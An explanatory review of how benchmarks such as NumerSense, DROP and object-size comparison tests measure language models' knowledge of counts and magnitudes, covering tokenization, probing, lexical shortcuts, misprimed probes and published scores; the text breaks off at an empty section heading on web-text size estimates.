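# What NumerSense, DROP and related benchmarks show about language models' knowledge of numbers and quantities

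## What it means for a language model to know a quantity

A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Numeracy is the ability to understand and work with numbers, and researchers have built tests to measure it in language models. NumerSense blanks out the number word in sentences about everyday counts, and DROP contains questions about the numbers in a paragraph. A high score on such a test has at least two possible explanations. The model may have some internal measure of how large the quantities are, or it may have learned from its training text which numbers usually appear near which words. Both would produce the same answer to most ordinary questions, so a score alone cannot distinguish them.

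Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, distinguish a number, a mathematical object with a definite size, from a numeral, a symbol for it. "580", "5.8 × 10^2" and "five hundred and eighty" are three numerals for one number. Magnitude is the size of the number or quantity that a numeral stands for, taking into account its unit if it has one. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, although 110 is far larger than 1.2. Spithourakis and Riedel say a numerate model should rank the claim that John is 1.75 metres tall above the claim that he is 999.999 metres tall, much as a literate model ranks "I eat an apple" above "An apple eats me".

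### Four separate abilities

Most people can recall without looking it up that an ant has six legs, and any other answer is equally wrong, whether five or fifty. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced NumerSense, tested only exact facts of this sort and left out ranges such as the weight of a tiger.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab use the example of a web page that says African elephants weigh from 5,000 to more than 14,000 pounds. No single figure is correct, so knowing an elephant's weight means knowing its rough scale, which is tonnes rather than kilograms. Numerical commonsense is the everyday knowledge that people have, without looking it up, of both counts and typical amounts like this one.

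Computing with numbers in a text needs much less knowledge of the world. Suppose a match report mentions field goals of 22 and 48 yards, and the question is how much longer the second was. The model has to find the two numbers, identify subtraction as the right operation, and produce 26.

The fourth ability is judging which of two numerals is larger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) uses the pair 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. The model only has to compare 570 with 580, which requires no facts about animals, no passage and hardly any arithmetic.

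The survey *Representing Numbers in NLP* (Thawani et al., 2021) sorts seven such tasks by whether they are exact or approximate, and whether they are abstract or grounded in units and things. Giving the number of legs on an ant is exact and grounded, estimating an elephant's weight is approximate and grounded, and comparing two bare numerals is abstract. Research on human number cognition also treats these as different tasks, and *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) adopts separate tasks from that research for set size, comparison, arithmetic and order.

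A model could have any one of the four without the others. A model that has memorized the phrase "ants have six legs" can complete it without having learned that six is more than four. A rough sense of scale is little help with exact facts, because knowing that insects have a handful of legs doesn't settle whether they have six or eight. Column subtraction needs a table of single-digit results and a rule for borrowing, and a pocket calculator can subtract without any information about what a yard is. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) makes the same distinction between representing a value and carrying out a procedure, and points out that a system can carry out the procedure correctly without representing what its symbols mean.

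Comparison is the hardest case to interpret, because a model can compare whole numbers written in ordinary digits by following a simple rule. The numeral with more digits is larger, and if the lengths match, the larger numeral is the one with the larger digit at the first place, from the left, where they differ. This rule is enough to compare 570 and 580, and it requires knowing only the order of the ten digits. It fails on decimals (9.11 has more digits than 9.9 but is smaller) and on pairs that mix notations, so such pairs make more informative questions.

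### How numerals reach a model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Designers usually choose the vocabulary so that text takes up few tokens, and for a long time they gave numerals no special treatment. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of the price $799, which becomes "79" followed by "9", neither of which gives much indication of an amount just under $800.

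Newer model families have explicit rules for splitting numerals into tokens, but the rules differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that early Llama models and the Qwen models split every numeral into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows that 2718281.828459045 becomes sixteen digits and a decimal point under the single-digit scheme, and 271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459 and 045 under the other. The first token, 271, stands for 2,710,000 here, but a model reading from left to right processes it before the tokens that show how many digits follow.

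The way a tokenizer splits a numeral can also reveal information about its size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Llama-3 uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100, whereas Qwen and Gemma use one for 9, two for 10 and 99, and three for 100. When each digit is a separate token, the number of tokens roughly indicates the numeral's magnitude.

The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Nothing in the standard design ties the embedding of 153 to that of 154. Dutulescu and colleagues wonder how many times 153 would have to appear in the training text before a model could "know" how it differs from its neighbour. The training objective doesn't directly account for how close two numbers are either. In its usual form, the penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token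 that came next. If that token was 8 and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.8 was assigned to 7 and 9 or to 300.

Anything a model learns about magnitude therefore comes indirectly, from the words that appear around numerals. The Stanford AI Lab researchers suggest that sentences that put "5,000 pounds" next to "elephants" transfer information about scale from the numeral to the noun. This can work well only if the model has already learned something about the numeral.

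### Masked and generative models

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by choosing 15% of the tokens in a text at random, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. This task, called masked-word prediction, can also be used to ask the model questions. Given "An ant has ___ legs", BERT produces a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a tester can check where "six" ranks. The blank holds a single token, so the format suits "six" much better than "14,000".

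Generative models, including the GPT series, predict each token only from those before it. After "An ant has", the input does not yet include "legs", so "antennae" and "a" are plausible next words as well as "six". Testers avoid this problem by asking a direct question, or by filling in each candidate number and comparing the probabilities of the complete sentences. Generative models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same question may therefore measure recall in BERT and a worked calculation in a current chatbot, so a difference in their scores need not reflect a difference in what they have stored about numbers.

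### Zero-shot tests and fine-tuning

Both kinds of model are first pre-trained on a large body of general text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, defines the options after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task itself, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and changes the model's weights, the adjustable values that store what it has learned. Zero-shot and few-shot testing leave the weights unchanged. A zero-shot test supplies only the question or an instruction, while a few-shot test puts some worked examples, usually 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 work, before the question.

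Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores can both mislead. Brown and colleagues concede that a zero-shot test can be unfairly hard, since even a person may not be able to tell what form the answer should take. A low zero-shot score may therefore reflect confusion about the format more than a lack of knowledge about numbers. Fine-tuning removes that confusion, but if the training examples come from the same source as the test, the model can learn quirks that the two share. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, mention one in DROP, where the most common answer to a question beginning "How many" is 2. Zero-shot testing avoids such dataset-specific quirks, but not regularities found throughout the pre-training text.

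### What cues predict and what magnitude predicts

A lexical cue is a word or pattern of words that lets a model reach the right answer without using the quantity the question is about. For example, a model that answers "four" whenever "legs" follows the blank will be right about dogs, horses and cats. Lin and colleagues check for this by filling the first blank in "a ___ usually has ___ legs" with 1,000 random words and seeing whether one number dominates the predictions for the second blank, regardless of the word in the first.

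*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls rules of this type shortcuts and uses a toy example to show why ordinary testing misses them. A network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left. The network could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules work equally well on test pictures with the same layout. Only a picture with a star where the moons were in training can show whether the network uses shape or position.

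Knowledge is harder to distinguish from word association when a model recalls a fact. The link from "ant" and "legs" to "six" is an association between words, but a fill-in-the-blank test requires nothing more. A cue is suspect when it ignores something that should affect the answer, in this case the animal. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) make this precise for comparisons in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They call a cue a heuristic if a rule that uses it alone gives the wrong answer for at least one possible input. By that definition, the digit rule for whole numbers is not a heuristic because it is always correct within its range, but choosing the larger numeral is a heuristic when the units can differ.

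The two explanations part company when a tester changes something:

| Change | Example | Answer rests on a cue | Answer rests on the fact or the magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, same correct answer | "round" goes in before "wheels" | May change, if the new word disturbs the cue | Stays |
| Content, new correct answer | "ant" becomes "spider" | Tends to stay at the old number | Moves from six to eight |
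| Notation | 580 becomes 5.8 × 10^2 | May change, because the tokens differ | Stays |
| Values | 48 yards becomes 61 in the passage | Gets worse as the numbers become less familiar | Follows the new value |

The choice of items matters because a model can get some comparisons right while ignoring the power of ten. A model that compares only the leading parts of the numerals would correctly pick 580 over 5.7 × 10^2, which is 570, because 580 exceeds 5.7. It would also pick 580 over 5.9 × 10^2, which is 590, so a test needs pairs like this second one to detect the error.

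Units allow a finer test. Sasaki and colleagues measure how far apart two quantities are by a margin,

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the numerals and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units on a common scale. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the numerals contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and the second length wins narrowly. For 1.10 m against 1.20 m the margin is the same −0.04, but the units contribute nothing. A model that first put both lengths on a shared scale should find the two pairs about equally hard, apart from any error that creeps in during conversion. A model that adds up separate hints from numerals and units should find the first pair harder, because there the hints pull in opposite directions. Errors on close pairs are not enough to decide the matter, since both accounts predict those.

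Passing such tests proves less than failing them. Contrast sets pair a test item with small expert edits that usually change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues say these sets can reveal a wrong rule but cannot confirm a right one, because nobody can write every possible edit. The original test has the same limitation.

### Kinds of evidence

Altered questions are only one source of evidence. Researchers also recheck and relabel test items, because some have a wrong reference answer or no single right one. This label noise can make a competent model look worse than it is. Other studies search the training text to see whether a model does better on numerals and facts that appear there often. A model that grasps magnitude, rather than just remembering phrases, should also do well on rare numerals. Direct comparison questions test whether a model can compare sizes without relying on a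 passage or world knowledge.

The remaining source is the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers usually study it with a linear probe, a simple model trained to read one property from that list. If h is the internal state at the end of a numeral, the probe computes w · h + b. The researcher fits w and b so that the result approximates the logarithm of the numeral's value, then tests the probe on numerals held back from the fitting. Yuchi and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, so an error of one means being off by a factor of two. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points without changing the model. Probes can also be applied to words for things, and the Stanford AI Lab researchers fit one to estimate the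 typical weight of a dog from the internal state for "dog".

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that a powerful probe may memorise its training examples, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. This is one reason to use a linear probe. Another safeguard is to train the probe on randomly assigned labels as well. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence that the model encodes the quantity. Researchers can also disagree about what a successful probe has found. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) discusses rival accounts on which a model stores a compressed overall magnitude, a separate code for each digit, or something closer to the spelling of the numeral. For example, 200 is closer to 199 than to 900 in magnitude, but closer to 900 in spelling.

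Even when a quantity can be read cleanly from a model's internal state, the model may not use that information when it answers. Belinkov stresses this limit, as do Yuchi and colleagues. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the part of the state that seems to encode size and check whether the answer shifts in the matching direction. Sasaki and colleagues do this for lengths and weights, altering the numeral difference and the unit difference separately.

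## How NumerSense tests everyday counts, and how models score

Lin and colleagues took the sentences in NumerSense, such as "A bicycle has ___ tires", from Open Mind Common Sense, the MIT Media Lab's crowdsourced collection of statements about everyday life. They extracted every sentence containing "no" or any number word from "zero" to "ten". They included "no" because people often use it in place of "zero", as in "There are no princes in the United States".

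Many of the extracted sentences were false or misspelled, and others contained a number word but no numerical fact. The team corrected what it could, and graduate students checked the results in two rounds. The 1,131 sentences that every checker accepted became the core probes.

Everyday objects account for 35.2% of the sentences, biology for 13.5%, geometry for 11.7%, mathematics for 7.3%, units for 6.3%, physics for 5.7% and geography for 2.9%. The other 17.5% are miscellaneous. Not all the sentences involve counts. "I will be ten next year, as I am nine now" needs addition and no knowledge of the world, and water freezes at zero degrees centigrade because of how people defined the scale. The data card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets, includes a training sentence further from the stated aim: "Black bears are about ___ metres tall", with the answer "two". That is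 a typical size, which Lin and colleagues meant to leave out.

In an early trial, the team noticed that adding an adjective near the blank could change a model's answer, so they wrote altered versions of the core probes. They took candidate adjectives from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts with entries such as "wheel, HasProperty, round", and annotators selected or edited them so that each new sentence remained true and natural. With these adversarial probes, the full set has 3,145 items.

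Lin and colleagues also collected 10,492 sentences for fine-tuning. They listed common nouns from image and video captions, then searched GenericsKB for sentences with those nouns and a number word. GenericsKB is a collection of general statements drawn from Simple Wikipedia, educational web pages and similar text. Using a different source from the test set makes the training and test sentences less likely to share quirks.

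The counts in the released files differ slightly from those in the paper. TensorFlow's *numer_sense* catalogue page lists 10,444 training sentences, 1,132 core probes and 3,146 probes in all. The published scores fit the released counts better. For example, RoBERTa-Large's core score of 45.85% is 519 out of 1,132, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,131 rounds to that percentage. The calculations below use the released counts, which give 2,014 altered sentences.

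### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a model reads "A bird usually has ___ legs" and gives "long" a probability of 0.30, "four" 0.25, "two" 0.20 and "three" 0.05, with the rest spread over other words. (These figures are invented.) The tester ignores "long", because only the twelve number words compete. The ranking is then "four", "two", "three", and the correct word is in second place. The item scores 0 on hit@1 and 1 on both hit@2 and hit@3. Averaged over all items, hit@k is

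hit@k = (items whose correct word ranks among the top k number words) / (all items).

Lin and colleagues report that BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, ranks "four" as the most likely number of legs for a bird, which gave the paper its title. To test GPT-2, they inserted each number word into the sentence in turn and compared the probabilities of the completed sentences.

Hit@1 treats all wrong answers alike. A model that gives a wrong number a probability of 0.25 and the right number 0.20 scores the same as one that gives them 0.90 and 0.01. This suits exact facts, but the score doesn't measure whether a model's wrong answers are close to the right number.

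Random guessing among twelve words would score 8.3% on hit@1 and 25% on hit@3. Always giving the most frequent answer would be a more useful baseline, since small numbers such as two and four are likely to be common in sentences about bodies and furniture. Lin and colleagues chart how often each number word is the answer, but they don't report that baseline. Submitting the same word for every item to the leaderboard would provide it, but no such entry appears there.

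The missing baseline, always giving the most common answer, could be well above 8.3%. In *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?*, Panas, Seth and Belle (2024) calculated this baseline for their own questions about the parts of animals and vehicles, and it was right about 45% of the time. Their set has unusually many zeros, so the figure doesn't carry over to NumerSense, but it shows that a constant answer can score well when a few numbers dominate. The problem is worse for hit@3, which gives a model credit if the correct answer is among its top three numbers.

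### Scores from 2020 and 2021

The table gives hit@1 in percent. The human scores and the model scores down to fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large come from Lin and colleagues. The T5 scores come from the leaderboard run by INK Lab, the University of Southern California group behind NumerSense. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on more text, and T5-11B is a Google model with 11 billion parameters (weights), about thirty times as many as RoBERTa-Large. The last column is a calculation explained in the next part.

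| Tested | Core probes | Full set | Altered sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.86 | 24.73 | 21.8 |
| BERT-Base | 31.98 | 25.24 | 21.4 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 36.04 | 28.39 | 24.1 |
| BERT-Large | 37.63 | 27.18 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.85 | 35.66 | 29.9 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 50.00 | 43.58 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 54.06 | 47.52 | 43.8 |
| T5-11B | 70.23 | 64.08 | 60.6 |
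| T5-11B with generated knowledge | 79.24 | 72.47 | 68.7 |
| People, without looking anything up | 89.7 | 88.3 | – |
| People, with Wikipedia | 96.3 | 93.7 | – |

Fine-tuning raised the core hit@1 of BERT-Large by about 12 points and of RoBERTa-Large by about 8. Hit@3 fell slightly for both, from 76.77% to 74.91% and from 80.04% to 79.15%, so fine-tuning seems mostly to have reordered numbers already near the top. Without any training on NumerSense, the larger T5-11B had done much better than either by early 2021, so using a larger model helped more than fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences.

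In the paper's abstract, Lin and colleagues compare the best model's score of 54.06% with 96.3% for people, a gap of 42 points. Those people, unlike the models, could consult Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues also tested people without outside information, who scored 89.7%. That is 36 points above the best model in the abstract and about 10 points above the best leaderboard entry.

The lower human figure is based on a sample of 300 items, so chance alone could move it by about three points either way. Three people answered each item and the majority answer counted, which is usually more accurate than one person working alone. The panel still missed one item in ten, which suggests that some of the sentences aren't common knowledge. Panas and colleagues also say that NumerSense includes specialist facts.

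Reference text helped people much more than it helped T5. A leaderboard entry that gave T5-11B sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and GenericsKB scored 70.41% on the core probes, answering two more correctly than T5-11B did without them. People gained nearly 7 points from looking things up. They could decide what to search for and whether a passage answered the question, while the T5 entry depended on whichever sentences the search returned.

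### What the added adjectives show

Every model in the table scores lower on the full set than on the core. The full set combines the core with altered sentences, so this gap understates how much worse the models do on the altered ones. RoBERTa-Large got 519 of the 1,132 core probes right and 1,122 of all 3,146, which means it got 603 of the 2,014 altered sentences right, or 29.9%. That is 16 points below its core score, compared with a drop of 10 points in the published figures.

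BERT-Large scores almost 6 points higher than BERT-Base on the core probes, but by the same calculation both score about 21% on the sentences altered by adding an adjective. T5-11B loses about 10 points, with or without generated knowledge, so the problem was smaller in the better models of 2021 but still present.

However, these drops don't prove that the adjectives changed the models' answers. Each core probe has about 1.8 altered versions on average, but some may have more than others. Many adjectives fit a sentence about wheels, while few may fit one about princes in the United States. If RoBERTa-Large had never changed an answer, but the core probes it got right had an average of 1.16 altered versions and those it got wrong had 2.30, it would still have scored 29.9% on the altered sentences.

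To settle this, we would need to know how often a model answers a core probe correctly but misses its altered version. Lin and colleagues give one example, in which BERT changes its answer from "four" to "two" when "round" is inserted before "wheels", but they give no overall rate. People lost only 1.4 points between the core and full sets when they couldn't use Wikipedia, and 2.6 when they could, so the altered sentences are not much harder for humans. But they could still be variants of facts that models find difficult. The drop is good reason to suspect that models depend on wording, but it is weaker evidence of how much they do.

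### Default answers

When Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the first blank of "a ___ usually has ___ legs", BERT-Large gave "four" an average probability of 39.3%, "two" 18.3% and "three" 10.1%. The highest average probability was 25.3% for "four" in "most ___ have ___ wheels" and 28.3% for "two" in "all ___ have ___ sides".

A default like this scores points on ordinary questions. Suppose a test asks how many legs each of ten animals has: a dog, a cat, a horse, a cow, a mouse, a lizard, a sparrow, a penguin, an ant and a spider. A program that always answers "four" scores 60%, and if its second choice is always "two", its hit@2 is 80%. Only its wrong first answers for the birds, the ant and the spider show that it has no information about animals, and a test with fewer of those animals would give it a higher score.

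Defaulting to four can be sensible. Most random words don't name an animal, and most mammals, tables and chairs have four legs, so a person asked about an unfamiliar thing might also say four. The default becomes an error when it overrides something more specific, as it does when BERT-Large gives a bird four legs. The averages don't show how often that happens. Measuring it would require comparing the probability of "four" for "bird" with its probability for a random word, and doing the same for many other animals.

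Lin and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa-Large is less biased than BERT-Large because its average probability for "four" legs is only 20.8%. But that average is taken over the whole vocabulary, while NumerSense's hit@1 score depends only on how number words rank against each other. RoBERTa-Large's average for "two" legs is 9.0%, so "four" is 2.3 times as probable as "two", compared with 2.1 times for BERT-Large. RoBERTa-Large's bias is weaker than BERT-Large's for wheels, but its bias toward "two" for sides is much stronger. By these ratios, neither model is consistently more biased across the three templates.

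Lin and colleagues also examine attention weights, which determine how much each word's internal state draws on the others. In "A bird usually has two legs", the smaller RoBERTa-Base assigns little weight from "two" to "bird" or "legs". They take this as a sign that the model may lose the connection between the number and the things it describes. This is weak evidence about recall, because the sentence already included the number and the model didn't have to supply it.

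### Misleading words before the question

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added a misleading word, unlike the harmless one in the adjective tests. They put a wrong answer and a question mark before a fill-in-the-blank sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and called the added word a misprime. BERT-Large's first choice was "fly" for the plain sentence and "talk" with the misprime. The misprime raised the log-probability of "talk" from −2.8 to −0.2, or from about 6% to 82% if the logarithms are natural.

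They used only questions that BERT-Large had already answered correctly, so its starting score was 100%. On 146 everyday facts from ConceptNet, using a randomly chosen word as the misprime cut precision by 52 points. Using a wrong answer that the model had ranked highly, though well below the right one, cut it by 83 points. With twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know" between the misprime and the question, the drop was still 71 points. On 7,034 encyclopaedic facts, the three drops were smaller, at 22, 60 and 41 points.

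Most of these facts don't involve numbers. The main exception is a group of 25 birth dates, where a random word in front lowered BERT-Large's score by 72 points and a highly ranked wrong answer lowered it by all 100. Kassner and Schütze note that such facts may be hard to store securely because the model's internal states are nearly identical for a sentence saying that Newton was born in 1641 and one saying 1642, even though only one can be true.

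BERT may have copied "talk" because its training rewards good guesses, and a word repeated from earlier in a text is often a good guess for what comes next. It may still have stored the fact that birds fly. Some answers were still right. With "Pigeon?" in front, BERT-Large narrowly identified a beagle as a dog. The experiment is strong evidence that recall in this model depended heavily on surrounding words, but weaker evidence that the facts were absent. The success of the next method suggests that the model had stored many of them.

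### Generated knowledge prompting

The best NumerSense entry uses one language model to write relevant facts and another to answer using those facts. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) prompted the first model with five handwritten examples and an instruction to generate numerical facts. One example pairs "penguins have ___ wings" with the statement "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." They avoided statements that gave the answer directly, such as "Penguins have two wings", because they wanted the examples to turn each question into a short piece of reasoning.

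GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then wrote up to twenty statements for each new question. T5-11B scored the possible answers on the bare question and again with each statement placed in front of it. The method selects the answer with the highest probability under any single version:

â = argmaxₐ max₀≤ₘ≤₂₀ p(a | qₘ),

where a is a possible answer, q₀ is the bare question and qₘ is the question with the m-th statement in front.

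For "clams have evolved to have ___ shells", T5-11B's top answer was "no", with a score of 0.37, while the correct answer, "two", scored 0.18. Adding a statement generated by GPT-3, "Clams have a bivalve shell", before the sentence raised the score for "two" to 0.89, making it the top answer.

The margin between a right and a wrong answer can also be tiny. For "an easel can have ___ or four legs", the model gave "two" and "three" 0.45 each. Adding a statement about tripods raised "three" to 0.46, which was enough to earn a full point, though a reader might well question whether "two" is wrong.

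Because the formula takes a maximum, one misleading statement can outweigh nineteen good ones if it makes the model confident in a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues asked two experts to check statements that had either corrected or spoiled an answer, on NumerSense and on a set of science questions. The experts judged 83% of the statements true and 72% helpful. They found 93% of those that had corrected an answer helpful, compared with only 21% of those that had spoiled one, and they judged 39% of the latter harmful. The method's successes therefore mostly came from relevant facts, as intended.

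Several controls help to explain the gain. On a development set of 200 items, where each item is worth half a point, the results for T5-11B were:

- 67.5% with the bare question;
- 68.5% with random sentences from GPT-3 in front;
- 70.5% with GPT-3's continuations of the question;
- 73.0% with GPT-3's direct answers to the question;
- 78.0% with the generated knowledge.

The first three are too close to separate with 200 items. With the full method, T5 answered 21 more items correctly than with the bare question, and its score on the core test set also rose by a large margin, from 70.23% to 79.24%. So neither extra text alone nor a hint that names the answer accounts for the improvement. GPT-3 answered only 60.5% correctly when asked directly with a few examples, so T5 was not just copying a stronger model's answers.

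The gain also depends on the size of the model that writes the statements. The full GPT-3 raised T5-11B's score by 10.5 points, and a version with 6.7 billion parameters raised it by 5. Versions with 1.3 billion and 0.4 billion parameters made no significant difference. GPT-3's own score rose by 9 points when it answered the questions using statements it had written.

GPT-3's weights were the same in both conditions, so the additional correct answers drew on information that it already stored but had not used when it saw only the bare question. A wrong answer on NumerSense can therefore mean either that the model never learned the count or that it failed to retrieve it. The gain is weaker evidence that GPT-3 understands magnitude. In the clam example, "bivalve" often occurs near "two", and a model could make that connection without any idea of how many two is.

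### Results after 2021

Later researchers mostly used NumerSense as one of many tests for general question-answering methods, and their scores vary widely with the format. *Crystal* (2023) trained T5-11B on ten sets of commonsense and science questions, none of them NumerSense, and the trained model scored 30.5% on the NumerSense development items. The same base model had scored 67.5% when Liu and colleagues gave it the sentences with a gap to fill, the format its original training had prepared it for. The two results don't show whether the new format or the extra training lowered the score, but the 37-point difference is larger than most differences between models in the table above.

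Training a model to write its own facts before answering recovered part of the loss. The 11-billion-parameter model in *Crystal* reached 41.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter one rose from 20.0% to 28.5%. The smallest, with 770 million parameters, stayed at 23.0%. In *Rainier* (2022), a 770-million-parameter model only wrote facts, which were given to a question-answering model of the same size. This raised accuracy on the development items from 26.5% to 30.0%, while statements from a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 raised it to 38.0%. On several other commonsense tests, the smaller model's statements had helped as much as GPT-3's or more. It seems that a model must have stored facts about everyday counts to write useful ones, and that small models have stored fewer of them.

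Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested chat models in *Vera*, a paper on whether models can tell true everyday statements from false ones. They turned each of the 200 NumerSense development items into eleven sentences, one for each possible number, and asked the models whether each sentence was correct. GPT-4 scored 69.0%, GPT-3.5 66.5% and ChatGPT 47.5%. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained on many tasks, scored 57.5% even though its training data included NumerSense.

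The format probably understates how well GPT-4 and ChatGPT do, as the researchers acknowledge. For GPT-3.5, they could compare the probability of "yes" across the eleven sentences and choose the highest, but the chat models returned only the word. If GPT-4 said "yes" to more than one sentence, the researchers picked one at random as its answer. GPT-4's scores without examples in *Vera* are all whole percentages, which would fit a sample of only 100 questions per test. Its 69.0% isn't directly comparable with the 78.0% for T5-11B with generated knowledge.

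Panas and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on new questions inspired by NumerSense, but with zero as the answer much more often. They listed the parts of nine subjects, including a sparrow, a human, a unicycle, a bicycle and a tricycle, and asked how many of each listed part every subject has. This gave 280 facts, such as that a sparrow has two legs and no wheels. Both models had trouble when the answer was zero. In early trials, GPT-4's answers included tusks, dorsal fins and at least ten suction cups for humans.

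When GPT-3.5 made errors, its answer usually depended on the subject of the sentence, and the part made little difference. For most parts it was asked about, it answered one for a unicycle, two for a bicycle and three for a tricycle. The exceptions were fingers on each hand and toes on each foot, where its answer depended on the part. BERT-Large had tended to tie the number to the part, giving four legs to whatever the sentence named.

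The researchers attribute the trouble with zero to the training text, because people seldom write down what a thing lacks. Kassner and Schütze had suggested a similar reason why BERT-Large wrongly completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". NumerSense contains some sentences whose answer is "no" or "zero", but it draws on things people thought worth stating, so it tests what things lack much less thoroughly than what they have.

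Much of GPT-3.5's apparent ignorance of everyday counts came from how the researchers asked. Panas and colleagues paired their facts into 6,003 comparisons, such as whether a sparrow has fewer legs than a tricycle has wheels. They also checked the individual counts, weighted by how often each appeared in a comparison. GPT-3.5 got about half of these counts right with no worked example in the prompt and over 80% with one, while GPT-4 scored between 81% and 87% in every version.

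Knowing both counts did not ensure a correct comparison. With the prompt that gave its best combined result, GPT-4 got both counts right in 75% of cases, but got both counts and the comparison right in only 42%. When the comparison was worded "is ___ than the number of", neither model ever answered "same", since "same than" is ungrammatical. Changing "than" to "to/than" allowed "same", and GPT-4's accuracy on the comparisons fell from 59% to 44%. These results support the claim that grammar influenced some answers that should have depended only on the two numbers. Panas and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that such models only imitate reasoning.

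Nobody appears to have published a NumerSense score for a model released in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The leaderboard's latest entry dates from September 2021, and recent work on numbers has moved to other tests. When Ni reviewed the field in August 2026, the literature search started from four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025: NumericBench, Number Cookbook, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Ranges. The older NumerSense scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. Leakage would also be a problem for a new test. The organisers withhold the test answers, but the core sentences came from a public collection, so a recent model's training text may include "A bicycle has two tires".

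## Tests of typical sizes, weights and prices

The same noun can refer to things of different sizes and weights. Dog breeds differ in weight, and a crane can be a bird or a building machine. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats a typical amount as a distribution, which gives the share of cases at each possible value. Most of the distribution for a dog's weight lies between 10 and 100 kg.

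This changes how a tester can mark an answer. If the reference weight is 20 kg, exact marking rejects 21 kg and 20 tonnes alike. Testers can instead ask only which of two things is heavier, compare whole distributions, or measure the error on a logarithmic scale:

e = log₁₀(estimate / reference).

If the true weight is 20 kg, an estimate of 40 kg has an error of 0.3, an estimate of 2 kg has an error of −1, and an estimate of 20 tonnes has an error of 3. Each unit of error is a factor of ten.

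Scores of this kind can expose mistakes that NumerSense cannot. NumerSense answers run from zero to ten, so a model can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand or confuse grams with kilograms. The Stanford AI Lab researchers describe a search system that misreads a web page and gives a building's height as 19 miles. A system with a rough idea of how tall buildings are could catch that error.

### Comparing pairs of objects

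In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) compared objects without using numerical values. They wanted to use verbs to infer facts that people seldom write down, such as that a house is bigger than its owner. For example, "x threw y" usually implies that x is larger and heavier than y. To check the results, they had crowd workers compare 3,656 pairs of objects by size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed.

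Workers could also answer that two things were similar or that no general relation held. Forbes and Choi kept a comparison if at least two of three workers agreed on a relation, which left 2,184 to 2,586 pairs for each property. All three workers agreed on 59% of pairs for size and 38% for speed.

The score is the share of pairs for which a system gives the majority's answer. Always choosing the most common answer scored 51%, a classifier using only word embeddings scored 66%, and the full system, which also used verbs, scored 70%. Because the workers disagreed so much, 100% was probably not a realistic target.

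In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) found that many of the questions made little sense. They inspected 100 pairs, agreed with the published label for only 57%, and judged 47% impossible to compare. One item compared the size of a father with that of clothes, and another compared the strength of a friend with that of a bed. About 95% of the test items included an object that also appeared in the training items, so a system could do well by remembering which objects tend to be large.

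When Elazar and colleagues divided the data again to prevent this, the score of the best system at the time, by Yang and colleagues, fell from 76% to about 70%. They then had new annotators recheck 7,322 comparisons and discarded 59.5% of them. The same system scored 87% on the cleaned test set. Bad questions had probably made the system look much weaker than it was, although the cleaned set also left out properties such as strength, which have few measurements on the web.

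Even with clean labels, a correct comparison doesn't show that a model has a usable estimate of either object. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports a direct test of this in large language models, whose choices between two things often contradicted the values they gave for those things. Larger models chose better, but their values were not always more accurate.

### Collecting typical amounts from web text

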